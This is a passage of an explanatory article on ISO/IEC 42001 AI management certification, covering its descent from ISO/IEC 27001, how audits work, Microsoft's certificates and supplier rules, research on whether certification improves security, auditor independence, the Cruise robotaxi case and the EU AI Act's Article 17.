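# ISO/IEC 27001 information security certification as the model for ISO/IEC 42001 AI management

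## How did ISO/IEC 27001 become the model for ISO/IEC 42001?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. Any company, public authority or charity that builds, sells or uses AI systems can voluntarily adopt the standard and then hire an independent auditor to certify that it meets the requirements. This arrangement copies one that has existed in information security since the late 1990s. Organisations obtain ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for how they protect information, and many business customers now expect their software suppliers to hold one.

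Both standards concern an organisation's processes. An auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 examines how the company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes. The auditor does not independently test whether a particular AI system gives accurate answers, treats people fairly or resists misuse. Most disputes about ISO/IEC 42001 depend on how far an audit of processes can replace a test of systems, including disputes over whether the standard can help a company comply with EU law or make the most advanced AI laboratories more secure.

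### Management systems, certificates and accreditation

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation works rather than for the products it makes. ISO/IEC 42001, formally titled *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), defines a management system as the connected elements through which an organisation sets policies and objectives and runs processes to achieve them, including its structure, roles, planning and day-to-day operation. A standard for motorcycle helmets, by contrast, is a product standard. It limits how much shock may reach the head in a drop test, which a laboratory can measure by dropping a helmet. A helmet maker with a certified quality management system has shown an auditor how it sets design targets, trains its staff and handles complaints, but its helmets may still be mediocre if it set low targets.

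The definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 follow the same logic. ISO/IEC define effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation does what it planned and gets the results it planned. Data have quality if they meet the organisation's own requirements for a specific context. Neither definition contains an outside benchmark, so the organisation sets its own criteria within the limits of the law, its contracts and the expectations of affected people.

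According to ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?*, an organisation can claim conformity with a management system standard, or be certified to it, only if the standard contains requirements and not just guidance. The organisation or a customer may carry out an audit, but only an audit by an independent third party can lead to a certificate.

ISO writes the standards but does not certify organisations. Separate certification bodies do that, and the organisation being audited normally pays them, which raises concerns about their competence and independence. To address these concerns, an accreditation body examines the certification body and formally recognises it as competent and impartial. Bell (2025) gives an example in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*. The firm Mastermind certified Microsoft's AI management system (AIMS) for its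 Copilot office assistant, and the International Accreditation Service accredits Mastermind.

Each certificate also has a scope, chosen by the organisation, which sets out the products, sites and activities it covers. If a company puts only one division in scope, then under ISO/IEC 42001 "the organization" means that division, and "top management" means the people who run it. Scopes can also be broad and terse. The certification body BSI lists an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for Microsoft Limited in the UK whose scope line runs from "Azure Cloud & AI" to human resources, without describing what the company does in each area.

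### From quality to security, privacy and AI

The idea began in manufacturing, where defence ministries and other large buyers could not inspect every part they bought. They required suppliers to run documented quality systems and inspected those instead. Britain turned the practice into a general standard, BS 5750, in 1979, and ISO drew on it for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, in 1987.

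Information security standards moved from advice to certifiable requirements in two stages. In 1995 the British Standards Institution published BS 7799, a code of practice that recommended security measures. Auditors could not certify organizations against it because it contained only advice. A second part, published in 1998, set requirements for an information security management system (ISMS), which made certification possible. ISO and IEC adopted the code of practice in 2000 (it is now ISO/IEC 27002) and the requirements in 2005 as ISO/IEC 27001, which they revised in 2013 and 2022.

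ISO and IEC next extended ISO/IEC 27001 to privacy. They published the extension, ISO/IEC 27701, in 2019, and an organisation needed an ISMS before it could certify its handling of personal data. A new edition in October 2025 made the privacy standard stand-alone. ISO/IEC 42001 was stand-alone from the start, so a company can hold an AI certificate without a security certificate. It still comes from the same joint ISO/IEC committee on information technology as ISO/IEC 27001. Subcommittee 42 wrote the AI standard, and subcommittee 27 is responsible for the security standard.

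| Year | Standard | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | ISO 9001 | Quality |
| 1995, 1998 | BS 7799, parts 1 and 2 | Information security |
| 2005 | ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security |
| 2019 | ISO/IEC 27701 | Privacy, as an extension of ISO/IEC 27001 |
| 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI |
| 2025 | ISO/IEC 27701, second edition | Privacy, stand-alone |

SOC 2 often appears beside ISO/IEC 27001 on suppliers' security pages, but it comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which introduced it in 2011 for companies that run services for others, such as cloud providers. An accountant examines the company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The accountant then issues a report containing an opinion, rather than a certificate. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls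 on a given date. A "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, and it includes the accountant's tests and their results. The opinion can be qualified, which means that the accountant found a material problem. A customer who reads a SOC 2 Type 2 report therefore learns much more about individual controls than one who sees an ISO certificate, which is normally a page or two long.

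### What ISO/IEC 42001 took from the security standard

By the 2010s ISO had many management system standards with similar content but different layouts. According to ANSI, the US member of ISO, this is why ISO created a common way of drafting them. DQS, a certification body, dates the foundations of the common structure to 2012, in Annex SL of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rules that standards committees follow. ISO revised the annex in 2021, with few changes of substance, and renamed the common structure the "harmonized structure".

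Standards that follow the harmonized structure share clause numbers, titles, core definitions and much of their text. ISO's list of them includes standards for information security, anti-bribery, adventure tourism and the sustainability of cocoa. A committee drafting a new one therefore starts with much of the document already written. The structure also makes adoption easier. A company with an ISMS already has a procedure for controlling documents, a programme of internal audits and a regular management review, and it can extend all of these to AI. ISO calls the result an "integrated" management system, a single system that meets several standards at once.

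The requirements in clauses 4 to 10 form a loop that quality engineers call plan-do-check-act.

- **Plan (clauses 4 to 7).** The company works out its circumstances: the laws that apply, the purpose of the software, and its own role as developer, provider or user of AI. It identifies the interested parties, including the applicants, and fixes the scope of its AIMS. It must even decide whether climate change is relevant, a line that belongs to the shared text and has little to do with AI. Its leaders then adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company sets out how it will assess and treat risks and how it will assess the software's impact on people, and it sets objectives. It also provides the resources, skills and documents that the work needs.
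- **Do (clause 8).** The company carries out the risk assessments, risk treatments and impact assessments that it planned.
- **Check (clause 9).** It monitors and measures the results, audits itself, and reports to its leaders, who review the whole system.
- **Act (clause 10).** Where it finds a nonconformity, meaning a requirement it has failed to meet, it removes the cause. Then the loop starts again.

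NQA, another certification body, matches the last three steps to the clauses in the same way.

The harmonized structure supplies only this skeleton. ISO 9001 shares it but has no catalogue of controls. ISO/IEC 42001 does have one, and both the catalogue and the method for using it come from ISO/IEC 27001. The clause numbers show the borrowing. In both standards, clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 cover risk assessment and risk treatment, and clauses 8.2 and 8.3 require the organisation to carry them out, with "AI" replacing "information security" in ISO/IEC 42001. The newer standard also adds clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4, on the AI system impact assessment.

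Under the method that ISO/IEC 42001 borrows from ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation identifies its risks and decides how to treat each one. It then picks the controls it needs. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a policy, a device or a routine check. The organisation compares its selection with the list in Annex A to make sure it has not overlooked any necessary controls. It may omit controls from Annex A and add its own, but it must write a Statement of Applicability that names the controls it applies and justifies what it includes and leaves out. In the definition of a control, ISO/IEC note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect," so a complete Statement of Applicability records decisions about risk but does not show whether the controls work.

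### The two standards compared

| | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The confidentiality, integrity and availability of information | The responsible development, provision and use of AI systems |
| Whose risks count | The organisation's | The organisation's, and those of individuals, groups and societies |
| Annex A controls | 93, in four themes: organisational, people, physical, technological | 38, under nine headings that include AI policy, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data and suppliers |
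| Freedom to leave controls out | Yes, with a justification in the Statement of Applicability | The same |
| AI system impact assessment | None | Required |

The kind of control matters more than the number, since one control can take a morning or occupy a whole department. Many of the security controls name a technical measure that an expert would recognise, such as backups, encryption, malware protection or restrictions on who may open which file. There is broad agreement on what a working backup is, and an auditor can ask to see one restored. The AI controls are largely instructions to define, document and assess. For testing, the organisation must define how it will verify and validate an AI system and specify the criteria. An AIMS therefore includes testing, but the company with the applicant-ranking software chooses the tests and the pass mark. If it decides that a certain gap in error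 rates between men and women is acceptable, and documents the decision properly, Annex A gives an auditor no figure to contradict it with.

The impact assessment is the largest addition to the security model. ISO/IEC define it as a formal, documented process through which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses the effects of AI on individuals, groups and societies. Information security mostly didn't need one, because a data breach that harms customers also harms the company and so appears in the company's own list of risks. An AI system, however, can work as its owner intends and still harm the people it is used to assess. If it wrongly rejects a job applicant, for example, the employer may never notice any loss. A risk assessment that considered only the organisation's interests would miss that applicant, so ISO/IEC 42001 requires a separate assessment of the effects on outsiders,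 though the organisation still conducts it.

### Microsoft's comparison and its certificates

Microsoft, which sells AI services and buys them from thousands of suppliers, wrote in an endnote to its 2024 book *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI* that ISO/IEC 42001 would provide "an AI equivalent to ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701", two standards it called foundational in cybersecurity and privacy. The endnote doesn't mention SOC 2, which people sometimes add to the comparison.

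Microsoft made the comparison with ISO/IEC 27001 in a passage on regulatory interoperability, meaning how countries can keep their AI rules compatible so that companies need not prove the same thing several times. It presented ISO/IEC 42001 as a help in setting up responsible AI processes and as a basis for third-party certification. For the most capable models, the same chapter separately proposes that developers notify governments before training, that models undergo safety tests for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and that governments license the providers of computing power. Microsoft also conceded that the science of evaluating AI was "unsettled". It was therefore claiming that certification could give companies evidence of good management to use in several countries, and did not offer the certificate as proof that a powerful model is safe.

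Microsoft's own first certificate, in March 2025, covered Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. In July Microsoft (2025) announced a second, for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, which gives customers access to models from OpenAI and others. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) adds GitHub Copilot to the list, alongside Microsoft 365 Copilot and Foundry, and describes Microsoft as one of few companies with certification across so broad a portfolio. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that at the 2026 renewal of the Copilot certificate, the auditor recorded no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement, for the second audit in a row. Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, was added to the scope. Between the two audits, Microsoft had made GPT-5 the default model and added Anthropic's Claude models as an option. The same management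 system covered the product before and after these changes, as one would expect if the certificate applies to the management of the product rather than to the model.

In its July announcement, Microsoft wrote that the certification demonstrates that the models themselves "prioritize responsible innovation", but an audit of an AIMS cannot show this. Microsoft's technical documentation is more careful than its marketing. Its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* states that customers may use the Copilot certificate in their own assessment but must still engage an assessor to examine their own organisation and how they have set up Copilot.

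*Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Vaiti, 2025) explained that Microsoft mapped every Annex A control to its existing practices in responsible AI, privacy and security. Microsoft may already have been doing what the standard requires, or the controls may be general enough to fit most large companies' existing arrangements. The mapping alone cannot show which is true, or how much Microsoft had to change to earn the certificate.

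### Microsoft's rule for suppliers

Microsoft added ISO/IEC 42001 to its supplier requirements before it held a certificate itself. Its Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance (SSPA) programme applies worldwide to suppliers that handle personal or confidential data or use AI systems in their work for it. They must confirm every year that they meet Microsoft's data protection requirements, and the purchasing software blocks new engagements with suppliers that have not. The tenth version of the programme, in September 2024, added an AI section (Section K) and requirements around ISO/IEC 42001, according to *Microsoft’s SSPA Program Update* (2025) by Schellman, a firm that assesses such suppliers.

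Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) turned the 2024 endnote into a purchasing rule. It required ISO/IEC 42001 certification for any service that involved a "Sensitive Use" system, such as credit scoring, university admissions, risk scores in criminal justice, medical diagnosis or synthetic media that could spread disinformation in elections. Other AI suppliers could choose between several packages of evidence, one of which combined ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27701 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

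The rule no longer applies. Under the twelfth version of Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), every AI supplier must provide independent assurance on Section K, through either an assessment against that section or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The guide makes no exception for sensitive uses. Microsoft also extended the requirement to suppliers that deploy AI systems, in addition to those that develop or own them.

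The programme still accepts the older certificates and reports. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can replace an independent assessment for some suppliers that hold confidential data, and those that handle personal data can submit it together with ISO/IEC 27701. Microsoft may accept a SOC 2 report for the security section if the accountant noted no qualifications. In the guide, Microsoft also tells companies that supply online software, "Please do not submit a datacenter certification." Microsoft wants a certificate that covers the service it is buying, and the warning suggests that suppliers had been submitting certificates for the building that houses the servers. The guide has no matching instruction about the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

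Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) also lists the removal of a requirement for red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. The previous version obliged suppliers to do this and to fix what they found before deployment. Schellman attributes the revision as a whole mainly to consolidation and gives no specific reason for this deletion. Suppliers may well continue testing, and Microsoft can still impose other conditions by contract. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which Microsoft still accepts for the whole of Section K, leaves the choice of tests to the supplier.

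## How much does a certificate prove?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate records an auditor's conclusion about a management system. How much it proves depends on what the auditor examined and how free the auditor was to report problems. Auditors follow much the same procedure as for ISO/IEC 27001, which has given researchers two decades of certificates to study.

### The audit, step by step

Suppose that a company sells software for ranking job applicants and wants a certificate.

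1. The company chooses the scope. ISO/IEC 27001 certificates cover anything from one local office to a whole corporation, according to Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (2026). This company might include the team that builds the ranking model and leave out the team that adapts it for each client.
2. The auditor reads the documents, including the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments and the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the company has chosen.
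3. In a second stage, normally on site, the auditor checks whether staff do what the documents describe. This means interviewing people and pulling a sample of records, such as the test report for one release of the software.
4. The auditor reports any nonconformities. A major one, such as a missing impact assessment, normally holds up the certificate until the company fixes it. For a minor one, such as a late review, a credible plan is usually enough.
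5. The certification body issues a certificate, typically for three years. Under ISO/IEC 27001, holders face a smaller surveillance audit every year and a full recertification audit after three, as Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, explain.

According to Özmen and colleagues, a first ISO/IEC 27001 certificate usually takes 6 to 18 months and costs more than €50,000. That cost includes staff training and consultants as well as the audit.

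Sampling keeps the audit affordable but can miss problems. If the company has written 200 impact assessments, 10 of them badly wrong, and the auditor picks 10 at random, there is a 59% chance that the auditor sees none of the bad ones. A good auditor will go straight to the riskiest cases instead of picking at random, which is one reason the choice of auditor matters.

In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Certification bodies must show that their audit teams understand both AI and auditing, and must allow enough time for each audit. Bodies that certify information security already had a similar supplement, ISO/IEC 27006. The new rules should make it harder for a firm without AI expertise to sell certificates.

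Even a clean audit shows only that the company met the standard's requirements within the chosen scope and in the records the auditor sampled. The auditor can confirm that the company ran its own tests and had a manager approve the results, but does not feed job applications into the hiring software to see whom it rejects. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) makes the same distinction for robots and vehicles.

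### What investors made of ISO/IEC 27001

Much of the research on ISO/IEC 27001 asks what a certificate does to a company's share price, perhaps because prices are public and breaches often are not. The usual method is the event study. Researchers use past prices, ideally about a year of them, to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and subtract that from what the shares did around the day of the news:

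abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the shares follow the market, and α is the part of their average return that doesn't depend on it. In an example from Malliouris and Simpson, a subsidiary of the outsourcing company Capita renewed a British security certificate on 6 December 2017. Given the market's return that day, Capita's shares should have risen by 0.039%. They rose by 0.787%, an abnormal return of 0.748%. Researchers add up each company's abnormal returns over a few days, then average the totals across companies.

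Two event studies of ISO/IEC 27001 reached opposite results. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* (Deane, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) covers 111 announcements by US-listed companies between 2005 and 2015, after the exclusion of 13 that coincided with other important news. Over two days, the shares rose by an average of 0.72% more than expected. Malliouris and Simpson took up to 76 certifications, nearly all from 2015 to 2018, from the directory of the Australian and New Zealand accreditation system. Most of the companies were outside the United States, and their shares did 1.17% worse than expected over six trading days. About 70% of the individual reactions were negative.

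The samples may explain part of the difference. Companies in the first study had chosen to publicise their certificates, while the second study drew its sample from a register, and 58 of its 76 certificates belonged to subsidiaries. But the reactions in both studies are oddly large. Deane and colleagues put the average cost of certification at about $100,000, and more for large companies. At the median market value in their sample, $6.9 billion, a gain of 0.72% is nearly $50 million. Whether prices rose or fell, investors were reacting to far more than the cost of the certificate, if they were reacting to the certificate at all.

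Two smaller studies found no benefit, according to Özmen and colleagues. Hsu and colleagues (2016) compared 25 certified firms in Europe and the United States with uncertified firms in the same sectors and found no positive effect on stock market performance. Tejay and Shoraka (2011) found no significant reaction among 32 US companies. Samples this small could easily miss a modest effect.

Podrecca (2023), in *ISO/IEC 27001*, used company accounts to compare 143 certified US-listed companies with uncertified ones of similar industry, size and past performance. Between the year of certification and two years later, the median certified company's return on assets, a measure of profitability, improved by 1.29 percentage points relative to its matches. Labour productivity also improved. Sales, however, grew faster than those of the matched companies mainly before and during certification. Podrecca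 attributes this to the certification process itself, but a simpler explanation could also be that growing companies win bigger customers, who ask for a certificate.

None of these figures measures security. A share price rises when investors expect more profit, and a certificate can increase profit by letting a company sell to customers who require one. For example, Malliouris and Simpson found that shares gained 1.06% over the six days surrounding 145 certifications to Cyber Essentials, a basic British security scheme. Cyber Essentials demands much less than ISO/IEC 27001, but companies need it to bid for certain government contracts. Malliouris and Simpson also warn that the fall in share prices after ISO/IEC 27001 certification does not show that the controls are ineffective. Share prices also don't reflect the harm to people whose data leak, unless the company ends up paying for it.

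### Breaches, controls and certificates

Studies of security itself have mixed results. A German survey by Mirtsch (2023), summarised by Özmen and colleagues, found fewer breaches at certified organisations. But careful companies may be both more likely to seek a certificate and harder to break into. Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard, a security researcher at NTNU in Norway, analysed how certification affected the technical security of electricity grid operators. The estimated effect was positive for small operators, inconclusive for medium-sized ones and negative for large ones. Small operators may gain most because they start with the least organised security, but that is a guess.

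The best evidence that security measures work comes from a study that examined the measures themselves rather than certificates. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, used a compulsory government survey of Israeli companies. In the raw data, companies with more security measures had more incidents. Companies often buy security after an attack, and attackers prefer the large companies that can afford it, which could explain this pattern.

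To get round this, Gandal and colleagues needed an instrumental variable, meaning something that led companies to adopt more measures but had no other connection with their incidents. They used whether a company had fully implemented government security guidance issued in June 2017, at least 18 months before the incidents in the survey. The sample was the 993 companies that knew about the guidance, 384 of which had implemented it in full.

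With this correction, the sign flipped. The riskiest companies were large ones with high revenue that sold online and used cloud services. For them, six basic measures cut the estimated probability of an incident within a year from 80% to 42%. The measures were strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption and software that its maker still supports.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from a cut of about 81 percentage points to an increase of about 5. The survey also counted attempted attacks as incidents if the company had to handle them. The method is invalid if companies that follow government guidance are safer for other reasons, such as more alert staff. Gandal and colleagues accept that their instrument is imperfect but argue that the likely error makes the measures look less effective than they are.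 If they are right, a certificate that pushes a company into adopting such measures should make it safer, but the survey data do not show how often certificates do that.

PECB, which sells ISO/IEC 27001 training and certification, looked at some of the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015 and reported that none of the companies held a certificate at the time. If 2% of companies were certified and certification did nothing to prevent breaches, a list of 20 breached companies would still include no certified company about 67% of the time (0.98 to the power 20). The list would need at least 149 companies before the chance of that result fell below 5%.

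The 2% is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. In 2025 Özmen and colleagues found certificates at 35 of 97 very large Finnish technology and communications firms, or 36%. If certificates had been that common among the companies on PECB's list, 20 uncertified victims in a row would be very unlikely to occur by chance. PECB would have to give the certification rate among comparable companies, but it gives only a worldwide count, about 24,000 certificates in 2014. It also says that the breached companies had not implemented the standard, or not "properly", which would let it dismiss almost any counterexample.

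### When the client pays the auditor

Even a thorough procedure fails if the auditor doesn't want to find problems. Certification bodies charge the companies they audit, and some also sell related services. DNV's *ISO/IEC 27001 Certification*, for example, lists training and gap analysis alongside the certificate. Research on environmental audits suggests that certification can work under these conditions, but also that auditors can fail badly.

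Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 US facilities and concluded that joining ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, improved facilities' compliance with government regulations. ISO 14001 resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in that auditors certify the management system and do not measure its results, such as a facility's emissions. So a process standard can change behaviour that outsiders care about, at least where government inspectors also check the results.

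*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

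The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of who pays. It also relied on a second measurement to catch false reports. Such a check is harder to arrange for a management system, where two honest auditors may disagree about whether a risk assessment is adequate. Accreditation does not change who chooses and pays the auditor.

A 2026 dispute over Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, raised the same worry about security audits. An anonymous whistleblower accused the company of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates and of steering customers to audit firms that approved them without proper testing. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis of leaked client reports, in which 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical standard text with the same grammatical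 errors. All 259 Type 2 reports, which cover a period of months, had identical auditor's conclusions, including the same missing word.

Delve denied the accusations, saying that it does not issue reports, independent auditors are responsible for their opinions, customers can choose their own auditors, and the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of ordinary templates. The accusations were still unproven when IANS reported them on 31 March 2026. Shared wording alone does not prove fraud, since auditors often reuse text. The allegation that someone wrote the conclusions before the observation periods ended is more serious, because no honest auditor could have known by then how the controls had performed over the full period.

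The textual evidence emerged because SOC 2 reports are long. ISO certificates are so short that hundreds of nearly identical ones would look normal.

One of Delve's clients, LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting applications to AI models, also had a malware incident in 2026. The incident does not show that LiteLLM's compliance documents were false or played any part in it, since attackers also get into companies with genuine certificates. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced that the company would renew its SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate with Vanta, another compliance company, and was looking for independent auditors. The announcement does not mention Delve or the malware.

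### What could an AI audit have found at Cruise?

ISO/IEC 42001 has a much shorter record than ISO/IEC 27001. None of its three-year certificates has yet run its full term, so anyone judging it has to rely largely on how the audits work and on experience with older standards.

The argument for certification is that it makes a company name someone who answers for each AI system and write down what could go wrong. If something does go wrong, investigators can see what the company knew and who accepted the risk. A certificate also saves work for buyers such as Microsoft, which cannot send their own auditors to every supplier. The objection is that a company can do all this and still release a system that behaves dangerously, because nobody outside the company has tested it.

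A robotaxi accident shows how far each side is right. In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over, with the pedestrian still underneath. Remote staff could not intervene before it finished pulling over. Investigators also criticised how Cruise communicated about the accident and reported it.

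Surve and colleagues divided clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 audit questions and applied them to the public record of the Cruise accident. They found enough evidence to assess 51 of the questions, and 50 of those were nonconformities. Accident reports focus on failures and rarely mention routine work that went well, so the score is less damning than it sounds. Surve and colleagues treat Cruise as a case for analysis, not as a company with a conforming AIMS, so the accident provides no evidence about how certified companies perform. They also knew the outcome, and used the same reports to code the answers and to interpret them.

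Two of the major nonconformities show the uses and limits of an audit. One concerned communication and disclosure. An auditor visiting before the accident could have checked whether Cruise had rules for what to tell regulators and whether anyone reviewed those reports for omissions. The other concerned the decision to pull over after the collision. An auditor could have asked to see the company's tests, but would have noticed the gap only by thinking of a case Cruise's engineers had missed, in which a person is trapped under the car. Finding out what the car would do requires a simulator or a test track.

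Surve and colleagues use audit evidence to decide where such tests should go, not to replace them. They tie each finding to a part of the system, such as its sensors, its decision-making or its human supervisors. They tried this on Meridian Robotics, a fictional maker of mobile robots whose records they wrote themselves. Meridian met 143 of the 159 requirements, or 90%. But only 49 of those 143, or 34%, reached the study's threshold for high assurance, which reflects how well the company monitors, improves and coordinates the practice concerned. Other ways of setting the threshold put the share between 22% and 46%.

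Meridian is a fictional company, so these percentages don't show how common such gaps are. It also had seven major nonconformities, so a competent auditor would normally have withheld the certificate. The records are more useful as examples of the kinds of weakness that can occur. Meridian did not monitor how well its AI models performed once the robots were in use. It had also left the robots' communication network out of the scope of its AIMS, although that network carried the commands to stop.

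## Does ISO/IEC 42001 satisfy Article 17 of the EU AI Act?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not satisfy Article 17, although it covers much of the work. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a product safety law for AI systems. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a documented quality management system (QMS). Since 2026 the EU has had its own standard for that QMS, EN 18286, and following it gives a company a legal benefit that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not.

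### What Article 17 requires

A provider is a company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts or medical devices, or if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement from the two European organisations that wrote the new standard, gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples of these purposes. Developers of general-purpose models have separate rules and a code of practice.

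Article 17(1) lists thirteen items, lettered (a) to (m):

- Two concern the law itself. The provider needs a strategy for regulatory compliance (a), including how it will handle later changes to the system. It must also set out which technical standards it applies, and how it will meet any legal requirements that those standards don't fully cover (e).
- Five concern building the system: design (b), quality control during development (c), testing and validation (d), data management (f) and the risk management system that Article 9 requires (g).
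- Three concern the period after release: post-market monitoring, meaning the systematic collection of evidence on how the system performs in use (h), the reporting of serious incidents (i), and communication with authorities, customers and others (j).
- Three concern the organisation: record-keeping (k), resources, including security of supply (l), and an accountability framework for managers and staff (m).

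Small providers may meet these requirements in proportion to their size. A company that already runs a QMS under another EU law, as medical device makers do, can add the AI requirements to it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the purposes in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Its preamble lists delays in preparing standards among the reasons. Article 17 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

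Most providers of Annex III systems will assess themselves. They verify that their QMS meets Article 17 and that their technical documentation shows the system meets the Act's other requirements. Certain biometric systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated. It examines the QMS, keeps it under surveillance and assesses proposed changes. AI in products that already need outside approval goes through the existing procedure for that product.

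The EU AI Act does not require a company that sells hiring software to use an outside auditor, but the company does need one to get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which is a voluntary standard.

### How a standard gains legal effect

EU product laws usually state what a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests a standard, and a European standards organisation writes it. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Only publication creates the presumption of conformity. Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, most of them at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, say the same condition applies to the AI Act's standards.

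Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities presume that a provider which follows a cited standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, though they can still ask questions. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes this presumption as rebuttable and as shifting the burden of proof in the provider's favour.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may use ISO/IEC 42001 as part of its evidence, but it must then show for itself that its arrangements meet each item of Article 17.

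ISO/IEC 42001 has no such citation, and the Commission seems to have ruled it out early. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final text of the Act. This is a second-hand report of a brief statement, but it is consistent with the standards organisations later writing a new standard for Article 17.

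The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 could be mistaken for a harmonised standard because its name begins with "EN". CEN, one of the two organisations behind EN 18286, approved it as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 on 13 March 2026 without changing the requirements, and CEN's members had until September to adopt it nationally. "EN" means only that European standards bodies have adopted the document, and the countries bound to adopt it include the United Kingdom, which has left the EU. A harmonised standard also has an Annex ZA, which matches its clauses to the provisions of the law. EN ISO/IEC 42001 has annexes A to D but no Annex ZA.

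### Does the difference in objectives matter?

The usual explanation for the mismatch is that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk in relation to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The definitions support this. ISO/IEC define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative, and the organisation decides which risks are acceptable.

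The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm means injury to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, an employer's savings on recruiters' salaries are not part of the risk.

But the contrast is easy to overstate, because the AI system impact assessment covers more than the company's own interests, and the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. A conscientious company could write the Act's aims into its own objectives and run a good system on that basis.

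The weakness of ISO/IEC 42001 is that clause 4.2 leaves the organisation to work out what its interested parties require and then determine "which of these requirements will be addressed" through its AI management system. The draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to identify the regulatory requirements that apply to its systems at every stage of their life, and to build them into a compliance strategy. CEN also redefines quality as compliance with the Act, whereas quality in ISO 9001 includes what customers expect.

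The control catalogue raises a similar problem. Smith explains that a standard for Article 17 may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to select from a list, as ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 do. This freedom lets one standard suit both a bank and a charity, but it is also the part of the ISO/IEC 27001 model that fits EU product law least well.

The standards also differ in scope, which for an AIMS under ISO/IEC 42001 is a set of activities, while for a QMS under EN 18286 it starts from a set of AI systems. A company with ten high-risk products can run one QMS for all of them, but each product needs its own requirements, tests and technical documentation. CMS call this approach product-centric, in contrast to the organisation-centric structure of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001.

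EN 18286 is still a process standard. The provider must set acceptance criteria and test each system against them before release, but it runs those tests itself or hires someone to run them. A QMS assessor looks more closely at the product than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does, but may not test it.

### The standard written for Article 17

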